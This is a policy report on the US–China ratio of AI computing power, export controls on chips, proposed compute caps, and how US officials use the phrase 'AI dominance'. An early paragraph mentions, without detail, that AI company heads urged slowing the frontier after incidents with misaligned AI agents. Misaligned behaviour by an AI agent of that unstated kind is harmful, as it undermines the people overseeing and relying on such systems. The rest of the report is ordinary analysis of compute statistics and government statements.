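# US and Chinese official positions on AI dominance and equal development rights, 2023 to 2026

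## What is a compute ratio, and where does it stand between the United States and China?

The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power. Since January 2025, the US government has named AI dominance as its goal. The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative) in October 2023, and has held since then that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. Neither position is stated in numbers, but an agreement to limit AI computing would need them. Which division of computing power could each government defend in public under such an agreement?

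The size of the US lead over China in computing power became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace at the frontier after a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) concluded that the United States could slow down without unacceptable risk to its national security, mainly because it has so much more computing power than China. That conclusion depends largely on the size of the lead, and published estimates range from about 5:1 to 12:1.

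### Compute, export controls and compute caps

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Since one chip can be many times as powerful as another, analysts convert a mixed collection into an equivalent number of a single model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the usual method, which divides a chip's peak operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic by the same figure for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent. The later H200 has more memory but the same processing performance, so one H200-equivalent equals one H100-equivalent. This method measures only peak speed and leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much work a chip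 does in practice.

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to send listed chips and chipmaking tools to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. According to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale. The controls on tools matter as much as the controls on chips, because they limit China's own chipmakers to older manufacturing processes.

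BIS has since loosened the rules, and in January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200 (Institute for Progress, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026). In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice for future policy between deal-making with Beijing and strict enforcement, and considers a middle path most likely.

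A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the AI compute that a country, a company, a cluster of linked chips or a single training run may use. Capping the national totals of the United States and China sets a ratio between them, which someone then has to defend. Equal totals give a ratio of 1:1, or parity, while a freeze on existing holdings would preserve the present imbalance. A cap on each training run applies equally to everyone and does not limit national totals, so it requires no agreed split. Parrack considers a different quantity, the compute that laboratories use for research and development, which they could limit while continuing to deploy AI.

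### The national shares

The compute ratio is US AI compute divided by Chinese AI compute, so 5:1 means that the United States has five times as much. The 5:1 figure, which is the one most people have seen, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In its dataset of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China had 15%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, publishes the same shares and dates them to May 2025. A chart in the bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) still showed them in February 2026.

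Counts of known supercomputers understate the total, which matters more for China than for the United States. Federal Reserve economists (2026), using Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published national shares on a different basis. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, so customs records show a great deal about where they go next. Using those records and estimates of Chinese production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's, including chips it makes itself, at about 10%, a ratio of 7.2:1.

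The 5:1 result counts known machines and the 7:1 result counts shipped chips. This change of method could account for much of the difference, so the two results do not establish a trend. The newer data offer better evidence of change. The US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release (何, 2026). China's share also depends heavily on the unit. The same report puts it at about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% by performance, because China relies on weaker chips.

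Other analysts put the ratio higher. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) placed it between 9:1 and 12:1 in April, defining a country's compute as its stock of processors weighted by the effectiveness of each. Parrack used 9:1 in October. The estimates differ by only a few percentage points of world compute. If the US share is 72%, then ratios of 7:1, 9:1 and 12:1 correspond to Chinese shares of about 10%, 8% and 6%. A one-point error in China's share changes the ratio by about 10%, compared with little more than 1% for the same error in the US share.

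China's share is harder to measure than the American share, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, which implies roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world and 2 million in China. If the United States held 16 million of them, the ratio would be 8:1 on the median estimate of smuggling, about 10:1 on the low estimate and about 5.5:1 on the high one. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore covers most of the range of published ratios.

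### What else changes the count

The first choice is whether to compare stock, which is all the compute a country has at a given date, or flow, which is what it adds over a period. In most industries the two would give similar results for years, but most AI compute is recent. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, around 70% of capacity at any date is less than a year old. The flow is growing too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that the compute in the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

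When one country gets most of a year's new compute, the ratio between the two countries' total stocks can therefore change quickly. If the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, their combined stock grows to 3.3 times its size in a year, and the United States gets twenty new units for every one that goes to China, the ratio rises from 7:1 to 13:1. If negotiators agreed to freeze stocks, the split would depend heavily on the date they chose, and a cap on additions would leave the existing gap in place.

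The ratio also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by ownership. A chip that Microsoft owns in Ireland is Irish by location but American by ownership. The US position looks somewhat stronger by ownership. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, and this excludes all other American owners. The smuggling estimates imply a Chinese share of around 9%, so the ratio for these five companies alone is about 8:1, close to Parrack's figure. Chinese firms have no comparable holdings abroad. McGuire, writing in December 2025, knew of no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

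Compute can also be measured in electrical power instead of operations. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's ownership data, puts China's share at about 11% in gigawatts and assumes it will rise to 15% by 2031.

The ratio also depends on which countries are counted on each side. The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, which leaves 18% in other countries. Counting all of that 18% with the United States would make the ratio 9:1, and counting it with China would make it 2.6:1. Nobody would propose either grouping, but a Chinese negotiator has an obvious reason to ask about compute in countries allied with the United States. On MUFG's figures, which give the European Union a little under 5%, adding the EU to the American side moves the ratio only from 5:1 to about 5.3:1.

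The ratios vary even more below the national level. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, far less than the national gap. At equal capability, this might make research only 1.9 times as fast, because research does not speed up in proportion to compute. The gap between single sites is wider than the national one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, a ratio of about 14:1 in favour of the United States. Caps on companies, sites and countries would therefore each start from a different ratio.

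### What China can make for itself

The national shares count the chips China has obtained from every source. China's domestic production is much smaller and indicates what the ratio could become if imports and smuggling stopped. Analysts usually compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's because Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips.

McGuire did this in December 2025 with two sets of assumptions. The median case used the high end of public estimates of Huawei's production. The high case doubled that figure to test whether the conclusion still held. Epoch AI revisited the subject in 2026 with a model of Huawei's memory supply.

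| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Nvidia chips, 2026 | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 6.75 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's chip production in 2025 matches the figure McGuire had chosen as implausibly generous. Huawei apparently made twice as many chips as the median case allowed, but its estimated share of compute for 2026 was still under 4% because each chip is so much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei, a ratio of 26:1. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6%.

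The bottleneck for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026. It attributes about 430,000 of them to a stockpile of foreign memory and to memory smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 to other smuggled memory. Half of the total, 750,000, use a slower kind of memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates an even wider gap for 2026. Its figures, which the Hudson Institute reproduces, are 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips or their equivalent for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43:1 and 111:1.

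None of these is a ratio between countries, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, American companies also use chips from Google and Amazon, and Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips. The comparison is still useful for showing that China's 10% share depends heavily on foreign hardware and that domestic production alone would not sustain it.

### How chip sales would change the ratio

If foreign hardware sustains China's share, Washington can raise or lower the ratio by deciding what to sell. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published shortly before the Trump administration approved H200 sales, is the fullest attempt to quantify this effect. It estimates the US advantage in compute manufactured in 2026, which is a flow rather than a stock, so its figures are not comparable to the 7:1 ratio.

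With no exports and no smuggling, the Institute for Progress put the US advantage at 21 to 49 times. The range is wide because of differences in the arithmetic the chips perform, not in how many chips are made. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while the H200 cannot. If developers learn to use 4-bit calculation widely, each Blackwell chip will provide more usable computing power, and the US lead will grow with no change in the hardware. The top of the range is probably too high, because the Institute assumed that Huawei's chips could not calculate in 4-bit either. Epoch AI has since credited the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship chip of 2026, with 4-bit calculation at twice its 8-bit speed. The same switch triples the speed of Nvidia's B300, so the US lead would still grow, but by less than the Institute estimated.

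Unrestricted H200 sales would drastically cut the US advantage, to between 4.0 and 1.3 times in 8-bit terms and between 6.7 and 2.1 times in 4-bit terms, depending on how much China wanted to buy. At the bottom of the 8-bit range, the two countries would come close to parity in new compute. McGuire reached a similar view by comparing H200 sales with China's own production, estimating that three million H200s in 2026, about 9% of the compute Nvidia would make that year, would exceed anything China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

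Both analyses argue for keeping the controls tight, and their most alarming numbers assume that China buys chips on a very large scale, which it has not done. The January 2026 rule limits Chinese purchases to half the volume sold to US customers, and estimates of how many chips that would allow range from one million (the Institute for Progress) to two million (Phillips-Robins and Tan). Actual trade has been smaller, and Nvidia, which has licences for limited quantities, expects no meaningful shipments soon. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes this to restrictions by both governments. For now, Beijing is helping to keep the ratio high by declining chips that Washington would allow it to buy.

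### China's own statistics

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports the country's total computing power in exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) and gives a separate figure for "intelligent" computing, meaning AI. A ratio of an American figure to either of these would mean very little.

A figure in exaflops is definite only when the number format is known. Nvidia's GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and 15,000 trillion in 4-bit, so the stated capacity of the same chips can triple with the choice of format. The broader Chinese total also includes ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers, which the estimates of AI chips exclude. Official totals report installed capacity that outsiders cannot check machine by machine, whereas the private estimates add up shipments or individual sites. The Federal Reserve's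 economists commented on the general opacity of China's data when they explained their own figures.

The US government has no data series to match the Chinese ministry's, and the Federal Reserve's comparison rests on a private group's dataset. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that an official estimate would have to establish the number of chips already installed in China, the capacity of its factories, legal imports, smuggling, and how long chips last. Commerce Department officials put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, a quarter of what Epoch AI later estimated. Two governments negotiating a cap would each know which counting method favoured it, and they would have to agree on a method before they could agree on a ratio.

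### Rented compute and the baseline

US export controls stop Chinese companies from owning advanced American chips but let them rent the same chips through cloud services. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 article, points out that there is no limit on these rentals, even for the newest chips, and that cloud providers do not publish the amounts. The rented chips count as American by location and ownership but as Chinese by use.

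With 75% of world compute in the United States and 15% in China, the ratio is 75 ÷ 15, or 5:1. If Chinese firms rent 3% of the world's compute from data centres in the United States, counting that 3% as China's changes the ratio to 72 ÷ 18, or 4:1. The table repeats the calculation with the shares of October 2026. The rental amounts are hypothetical because the true amount is unknown.

| Share of world compute that Chinese firms rent in the US | Ratio with 2025 shares (75% and 15%) | Ratio with 2026 shares (72% and 10%) |
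|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0:1 | 7.2:1 |
| 1% | 4.6:1 | 6.5:1 |
| 3% | 4.0:1 | 5.3:1 |
| 5% | 3.5:1 | 4.5:1 |
| 10% | 2.6:1 | 3.1:1 |

Three per cent of the world's AI compute is a plausible amount for Chinese firms to rent, since one American company, xAI, held about that much at the end of 2025. If the rented chips were in a third country such as Malaysia, only the Chinese side of the ratio would change, and it would fall from 7.2:1 to 5.5:1. No plausible amount of renting would lead to parity, because on the 2026 shares Chinese firms would have to rent 31% of the world's AI compute.

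The rest of this report uses a US-to-China compute ratio of 7:1 as its baseline. The ratio is based on Epoch AI's shares of October 2026 and counts compute acquired since 2022 by the country where it ended up. Rented chips count towards the country where they are located. Although the ratio compares cumulative additions, it measures stock well enough because so little of today's compute is older than 2022. It is a central figure with wide margins, since counting by ownership would move it towards 9:1 and counting by use towards 5:1 or lower.

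### Which statements count as official

Whether a government could defend a ratio in public depends on how well the ratio fits its declared position, meaning what it has said officially and in public, not what it might accept in private. Some official statements are much harder to take back than others, so it helps to rank them by that difficulty.

Law and regulation rank highest. The BIS rule of January 2026 sets what companies may ship, carries penalties, and stays in force until BIS or a court changes it. Strategy documents, such as China's 2023 Initiative, come next. They state the position of the government as a whole and officials quote them for years, but nobody can enforce them. A leader's speech ranks third. It is more visible than a law or strategy document but easier to revise, since the leader can change the position in the next speech. A spokesperson's remark ranks lowest. It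 usually repeats an existing position, and a superior can correct it the next day.

The ranking is by durability, and events often happen in the opposite order. President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, and BIS wrote the rule a month later. Exact wording also matters at every level. In November 2025, Trump said that only the United States would have the most advanced AI chips. The December announcement did not strictly contradict this, because the H200 was a generation old by then.

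The order also fits the United States better than China. In China the Communist Party directs the state, and a speech by Xi Jinping can matter more than a ministry's regulation, so his speeches deserve more weight than third place gives them.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants Washington to permit chip exports only while US data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. The ratio is unusually exact, and a negotiator can infer something from it about the resistance a lower one might meet in Congress. But it is one legislator's proposal, and it does not commit the US government unless Congress enacts it or the administration adopts it.

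## What does the US government mean by AI dominance?

No president has adopted a target like Moolenaar's tenfold lead. The executive branch's goal since January 2025 has been AI dominance, and officials have used the phrase to mean at least four things: that American models are the most capable in the world, that the United States has the most compute, that American companies supply most of the world's AI, and that the United States keeps rivals from getting the technology they need to catch up. These aims usually go together, but under a cap that gave both countries equal compute, American companies could still build the best models and sell them to most of the world.

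### A lead with no upper limit

US officials sought an open-ended lead before they adopted the word "dominance". For years, US export controls followed what Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. In a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he abandoned that approach for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

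Under a sliding scale, a chip that China cannot buy today becomes available a few years later, once American companies have moved on to better ones, so China's technology improves at roughly the American pace. Under a policy of the largest possible lead, the United States is never far enough ahead to relax its restrictions. Sullivan did not say how large the lead should be, and it is hard to see how his formula could produce a number. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips a month after his remarks.

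Sullivan thought the US could seek the largest possible lead and still negotiate. On the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summarised the later Biden policy in retrospect as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to keep it from becoming a conflict.

Biden's own documents on AI were milder. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for the United States to lead but said that technological advances were not the only measure of leadership. Leading also meant developing safeguards and promoting them abroad, with "our competitors" as well as with allies. The order's principles use the word "dominant" in the context of competition policy, to describe companies whose control of chips and computing power might harm smaller rivals.

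A year later he sent the security agencies the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is more competitive in tone and much more explicit about compute. Its policy was to "preserve and expand" American advantages in AI, and it said that keeping the lead required the country to continue developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing infrastructure. These phrases describe quality rather than quantity, and a country could own the best data centre in the world without having more total compute than its rival. But the memorandum also lists computational power among the key drivers of AI progress, and a government that wants to expand its advantages would find it hard to accept having only as much compute as its rival. Biden still judged American success partly by the country's leadership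 in developing global norms. A classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI, so the public text may understate how far the administration wanted to go in denying them the technology.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The stated purposes are to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order uses a statutory definition of artificial intelligence but does not define dominance. It also includes nothing like Biden's second measure, safeguards and norms.

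The order's title and opening section use "leadership" for what seems to be the same thing as dominance, which suggests that the drafters did not see much difference. A country can sustain only what it already has, so "sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant in January 2025, and "enhance" means that its position should improve. Read literally, this makes the lead of January 2025 a minimum. If the lead is in compute, the nearest published figure is the 5:1 ratio from known supercomputers, which dates from May 2025. However, the order does not require measuring the lead in compute, and an official could just as well measure it in models or sales.

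### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the first long explanation of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, and used all four meanings in his speech. Bloomberg's clip *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) shows him saying that the United States was "the leader in AI" and that the administration planned to keep it that way, which is closest to a claim about capability. He also spoke about customers, saying that American AI would remain "the gold standard worldwide" and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

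Vance came closest to discussing compute when he said the future of AI would "be won by building" and gave power plants and chip factories as examples (The Washington Times, 2025). According to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he also said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop".

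Vance was speaking to potential customers, so his phrase about sales, "gold standard," understandably became the best known. VOA, the government's international broadcaster, built an editorial around it, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. Being the gold standard requires foreigners to prefer American companies' products, but it doesn't require any particular ratio of chips.

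### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is the fullest statement of the policy. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who called it a national security imperative "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is the strongest wording in any of the documents, though Trump was referring to technology in general, with AI as his example. "Unchallenged" is the most demanding word because it means more than a narrow lead in a close race.

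The plan apparently does not use its terms carefully enough to support a fine distinction between dominance and leadership. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Because the plan later describes America as already the global leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models, this wording suggests that dominance means more than leading. But the introduction also describes Trump's January order as a call to "retain dominance", which assumes that the country already has it.

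America's AI Action Plan argues for US dominance on the grounds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan does not define an ecosystem, which could include chips, data centres, developers and users. The argument appears to rest on a network effect. Developers write software for the system that most people use, people choose the system with the most software, and the largest system gradually becomes the standard. If this is right, having a lead matters more than its size, and a country with 60% of the world's users might set the standard as easily as one with 90%. The plan offers no evidence for this effect and does not estimate how large a lead it would require.

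The same passage calls for "the United States and its allies" to win the race, which puts allied countries on the American side. A Chinese negotiator might also count them there when comparing totals.

The chapter on diplomacy sets out one policy for friends and another for adversaries. For friends, it proposes exporting the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Groups of companies would assemble the packages, and government agencies would help arrange the deals. The plan warns that countries unable to buy from America would turn to its rivals.

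The plan describes advanced compute as essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, and concludes that "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is a matter of national security. It recommends exploring the use of location checks on advanced chips to confirm that they are not in countries of concern. It also proposes controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules mainly cover complete systems. If allies sell China what American companies cannot, the plan says Washington should consider secondary tariffs against them. The passage on compute refers to adversaries and countries of concern without naming China, although a neighbouring section on international bodies does name it.

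A negotiator could not use the plan to work out the smallest lead over China that Washington would accept. The plan gives no ratio of American to Chinese compute, no target for market share, and no minimum gap between the two countries' models, and it does not describe how the race would end. It directs defence and intelligence officials to compare how widely American and foreign security agencies use AI, and a testing centre in the Commerce Department to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, but neither exercise measures compute.

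Rubio again used a market meaning in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan. He said that America had to remain "the dominant force" in AI and that the world should continue to run on American technology. The table lists the four meanings, with examples of who has used each.

| Meaning of dominance | Who has used it | How to measure it | Is it possible with equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
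| More capable models | Vance; the Action Plan, which calls for "the most powerful AI systems" | Tests of the leading models | Yes, if American companies use compute more efficiently |
| More compute | Biden's 2024 memorandum, in part; Vance, when he spoke of building | The compute ratio | No |
| A larger share of world markets | Vance; Rubio; Kratsios | Sales, users and technical standards | Yes |
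| Denial to rivals | Sullivan, for advanced chips; Vance; the Action Plan | The chips and tools that China cannot obtain | Only if China could build equal compute without American technology |

### Why chip sales divide the four meanings

The difference between dominance as market share and dominance as denial matters most when the United States decides whether to sell chips to China, because sales increase American companies' market share but shrink the US lead in new compute. Suppose China wants ten units of new compute in a year but can make only two, while the United States adds seventy. If Washington bars all sales, China adds two units, the US advantage in new compute is 35:1, and American companies have none of the Chinese market. If Washington allows sales, China adds ten units, the advantage falls to 7:1, and American companies gain 80% of the Chinese market.

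Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the revenue pays for the next generation of American chips. They also want Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's products, since every developer who switches to Huawei helps Huawei improve and eventually compete abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

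Supporters of denial reply that a chip in a Chinese data centre trains Chinese models, whoever made it. Huawei's shortage of memory strengthens their case because it limits how many chips the company can make. Huawei could probably sell all of them even if Nvidia returned to the market, so American chips would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's. Beijing also weakens the argument for sales by discouraging purchases, because the United States cannot win market share if Chinese customers are not allowed to buy.

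The Action Plan avoids the conflict by separating buyers into allies, who can buy, and adversaries, who can't. This works only while China stays in the second group. When Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, he applied the market argument to China itself. Selling an older chip while withholding the newest closely resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned three years earlier. Renting partly resolves the conflict because an American cloud company keeps the chips while earning money from Chinese customers, but those customers still get the computing power.

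### The rejection of global governance

A compute cap would need some form of international agreement, and the administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Its position has hardened since August 2025, when it let a UN General Assembly resolution pass by consensus that created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The United States could have asked for a vote, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text about a group of former Soviet states, which it alone opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

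A month later, on 24 September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to centralise control of AI or govern it globally (Axios, 2025). He spoke directly after a Chinese vice foreign minister who had supported a central role for the UN. The dialogue opened the next day, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* cites the American position as evidence that not all countries supported it.

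The exact wording leaves some room for a compute agreement. Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, but in the same speech he praised the "cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations, and proposed to work through "dealmaking and diplomacy", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A cap that Washington and Beijing negotiated and checked themselves would be consistent with these statements, unlike one run by a new UN agency with its own inspectors. The Action Plan similarly recommends controls agreed among groups of countries and warns against relying only on multilateral treaty bodies.

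Kratsios later used broader wording. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as reported in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He added that the administration had now said this many times. His target was probably the same as before, because he went on to criticise "bureaucracies and centralised control". But he no longer mentioned international bodies, so readers could also take the sentence as a rejection of any binding agreement.

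The United States also forced a vote that month on the members of the scientific panel. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine cited reservations about the Russian nominee. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

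The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. The panel's job is to publish an annual report on the evidence, and it has no power to limit anyone's compute, so it could not have reduced the American lead. The objection suggests that the administration cares about who makes the rules as well as how they affect the American position. An agreement with a good ratio might not persuade it if the agreement came from the UN.

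### The wording since the Action Plan

The National Security Strategy of November 2025 uses less aggressive language about AI than Trump's opening statement in the Action Plan. It aims for American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing to "drive the world forward", which again mainly concerns markets and influence. The strategy uses "dominance" elsewhere, for American energy and the financial sector. It also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, while promising to prevent other countries from dominating. The administration evidently distinguishes dominance in a technology from domination of the world, although Chinese readers may find the distinction less clear.

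Trump usually talks about winning. When he launched the Action Plan in July 2025, he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. The plan compares this race to the space race, which had a finish that everyone could recognise, the 1969 Moon landing. Trump has not named an equivalent for AI. Without one, winning can only mean staying ahead, and an agreement that froze the two countries' positions would have to count as either a victory or the end of the race.

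Trump announced "super intelligence" as a new name for AI on September 22, 2026, the day he spoke at the UN (Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House (2026), in *Fact Sheet*). The order covers official documents and communications, and followed a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate accord (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

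Officials have adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI) unevenly. On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be the cause. He answered, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI", even though Trump has called people who do not use the new term "the enemy".

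The change in terminology could cause trouble in a negotiation, though it has little to do with how far ahead the United States wants to be. As Giella explains, AI companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The US government now uses it for every AI system, including spam filters. If a negotiator proposed to cap compute for superintelligence, an American official might think the cap covered all AI, while a Chinese official might think it covered only a few future systems. Executive Order 14179 still takes its definition of AI from a statute, which a president cannot change by renaming the technology.

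Trump defended the term again on 4 December 2026, calling it more accurate because the technology was "super" and not artificial. Giella also reported that he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. The remark shows some concern about the technology, but it does not weaken the goal of winning.

### Does dominance rule out parity?

On one view, dominance is just a more forceful word for leadership. The documents support this quite well. Executive Order 14179 uses "leadership" in its title and "dominance" in its policy section, and the Action Plan switches between the two without explanation. Officials also use "dominance" loosely when they talk about energy. The United States produces well under half of the world's oil, and officials who speak of energy dominance do not mean that it should produce several times as much as any rival. If AI dominance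 is equally loose, a president could sign an agreement at a much lower ratio than today's 7:1 and still claim to have kept US dominance.

The opposing view is that "dominance" excludes parity, and perhaps even a close second place. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the plan as an attempt to achieve and maintain supremacy in the race with China. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* went further, taking Kratsios's UN speech to mean that the United States would lead the world in AI in perpetuity. Kratsios said only that the country was resolved "to stand at the forefront" of frontier AI, a position two countries could share. Trump's phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged" is better evidence for the strict reading, because it would be hard to call the American position unchallenged if China had as much compute as the United States.

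The two views differ less about parity than they seem to. Even if dominance means only leadership, a 1:1 ratio would fall short because the United States would not be ahead in compute. The looser reading allows a small lead, so a 2:1 ratio would easily satisfy it, but a critic could say that 2:1 left the American position open to challenge. The texts do not show how large a lead the stricter reading would require.

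An American president who wanted to defend parity would therefore have to argue that dominance is about something other than compute. He could point to better models and to customers around the world, and quote Vance and Rubio in support. But parity would conflict with his own plan, which proposes to deny compute to adversaries. To get from 7:1 to parity, the United States would have to give up most of its compute, or China would have to add about six times its current compute. China cannot make nearly that many chips soon, so most of them would have to come from American companies or from factories that depend on American technology.

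Returning to Biden's language would not remove this obstacle. Biden's documents left more room for talks with competitors and for shared safeguards, but they also aimed to expand American advantages. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips, a goal incompatible with parity, more than two years before Trump made dominance official policy.

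## What numbers has Washington attached to its lead over China?

The strategy documents don't specify the size of the lead, but the officials who license chip exports have to decide how many chips to allow. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued three rules that included figures, and Representative Moolenaar proposed two sets of figures himself. Their limits on China range from 5% to 50% of a US quantity, but the quantity used differs from one limit to another.

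BIS sets its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing any limit below by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H200s.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Under the rule, eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips without limit. China and the other countries under a US arms embargo got no quota, because BIS would refuse their applications by default. Every other country, including India, got the same fixed quota.

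That amount was 790,000,000 TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200-equivalents, according to *The Parting Blow* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A government could double it by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls with Washington's, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 chips, did not count toward it, according to the regulatory text reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

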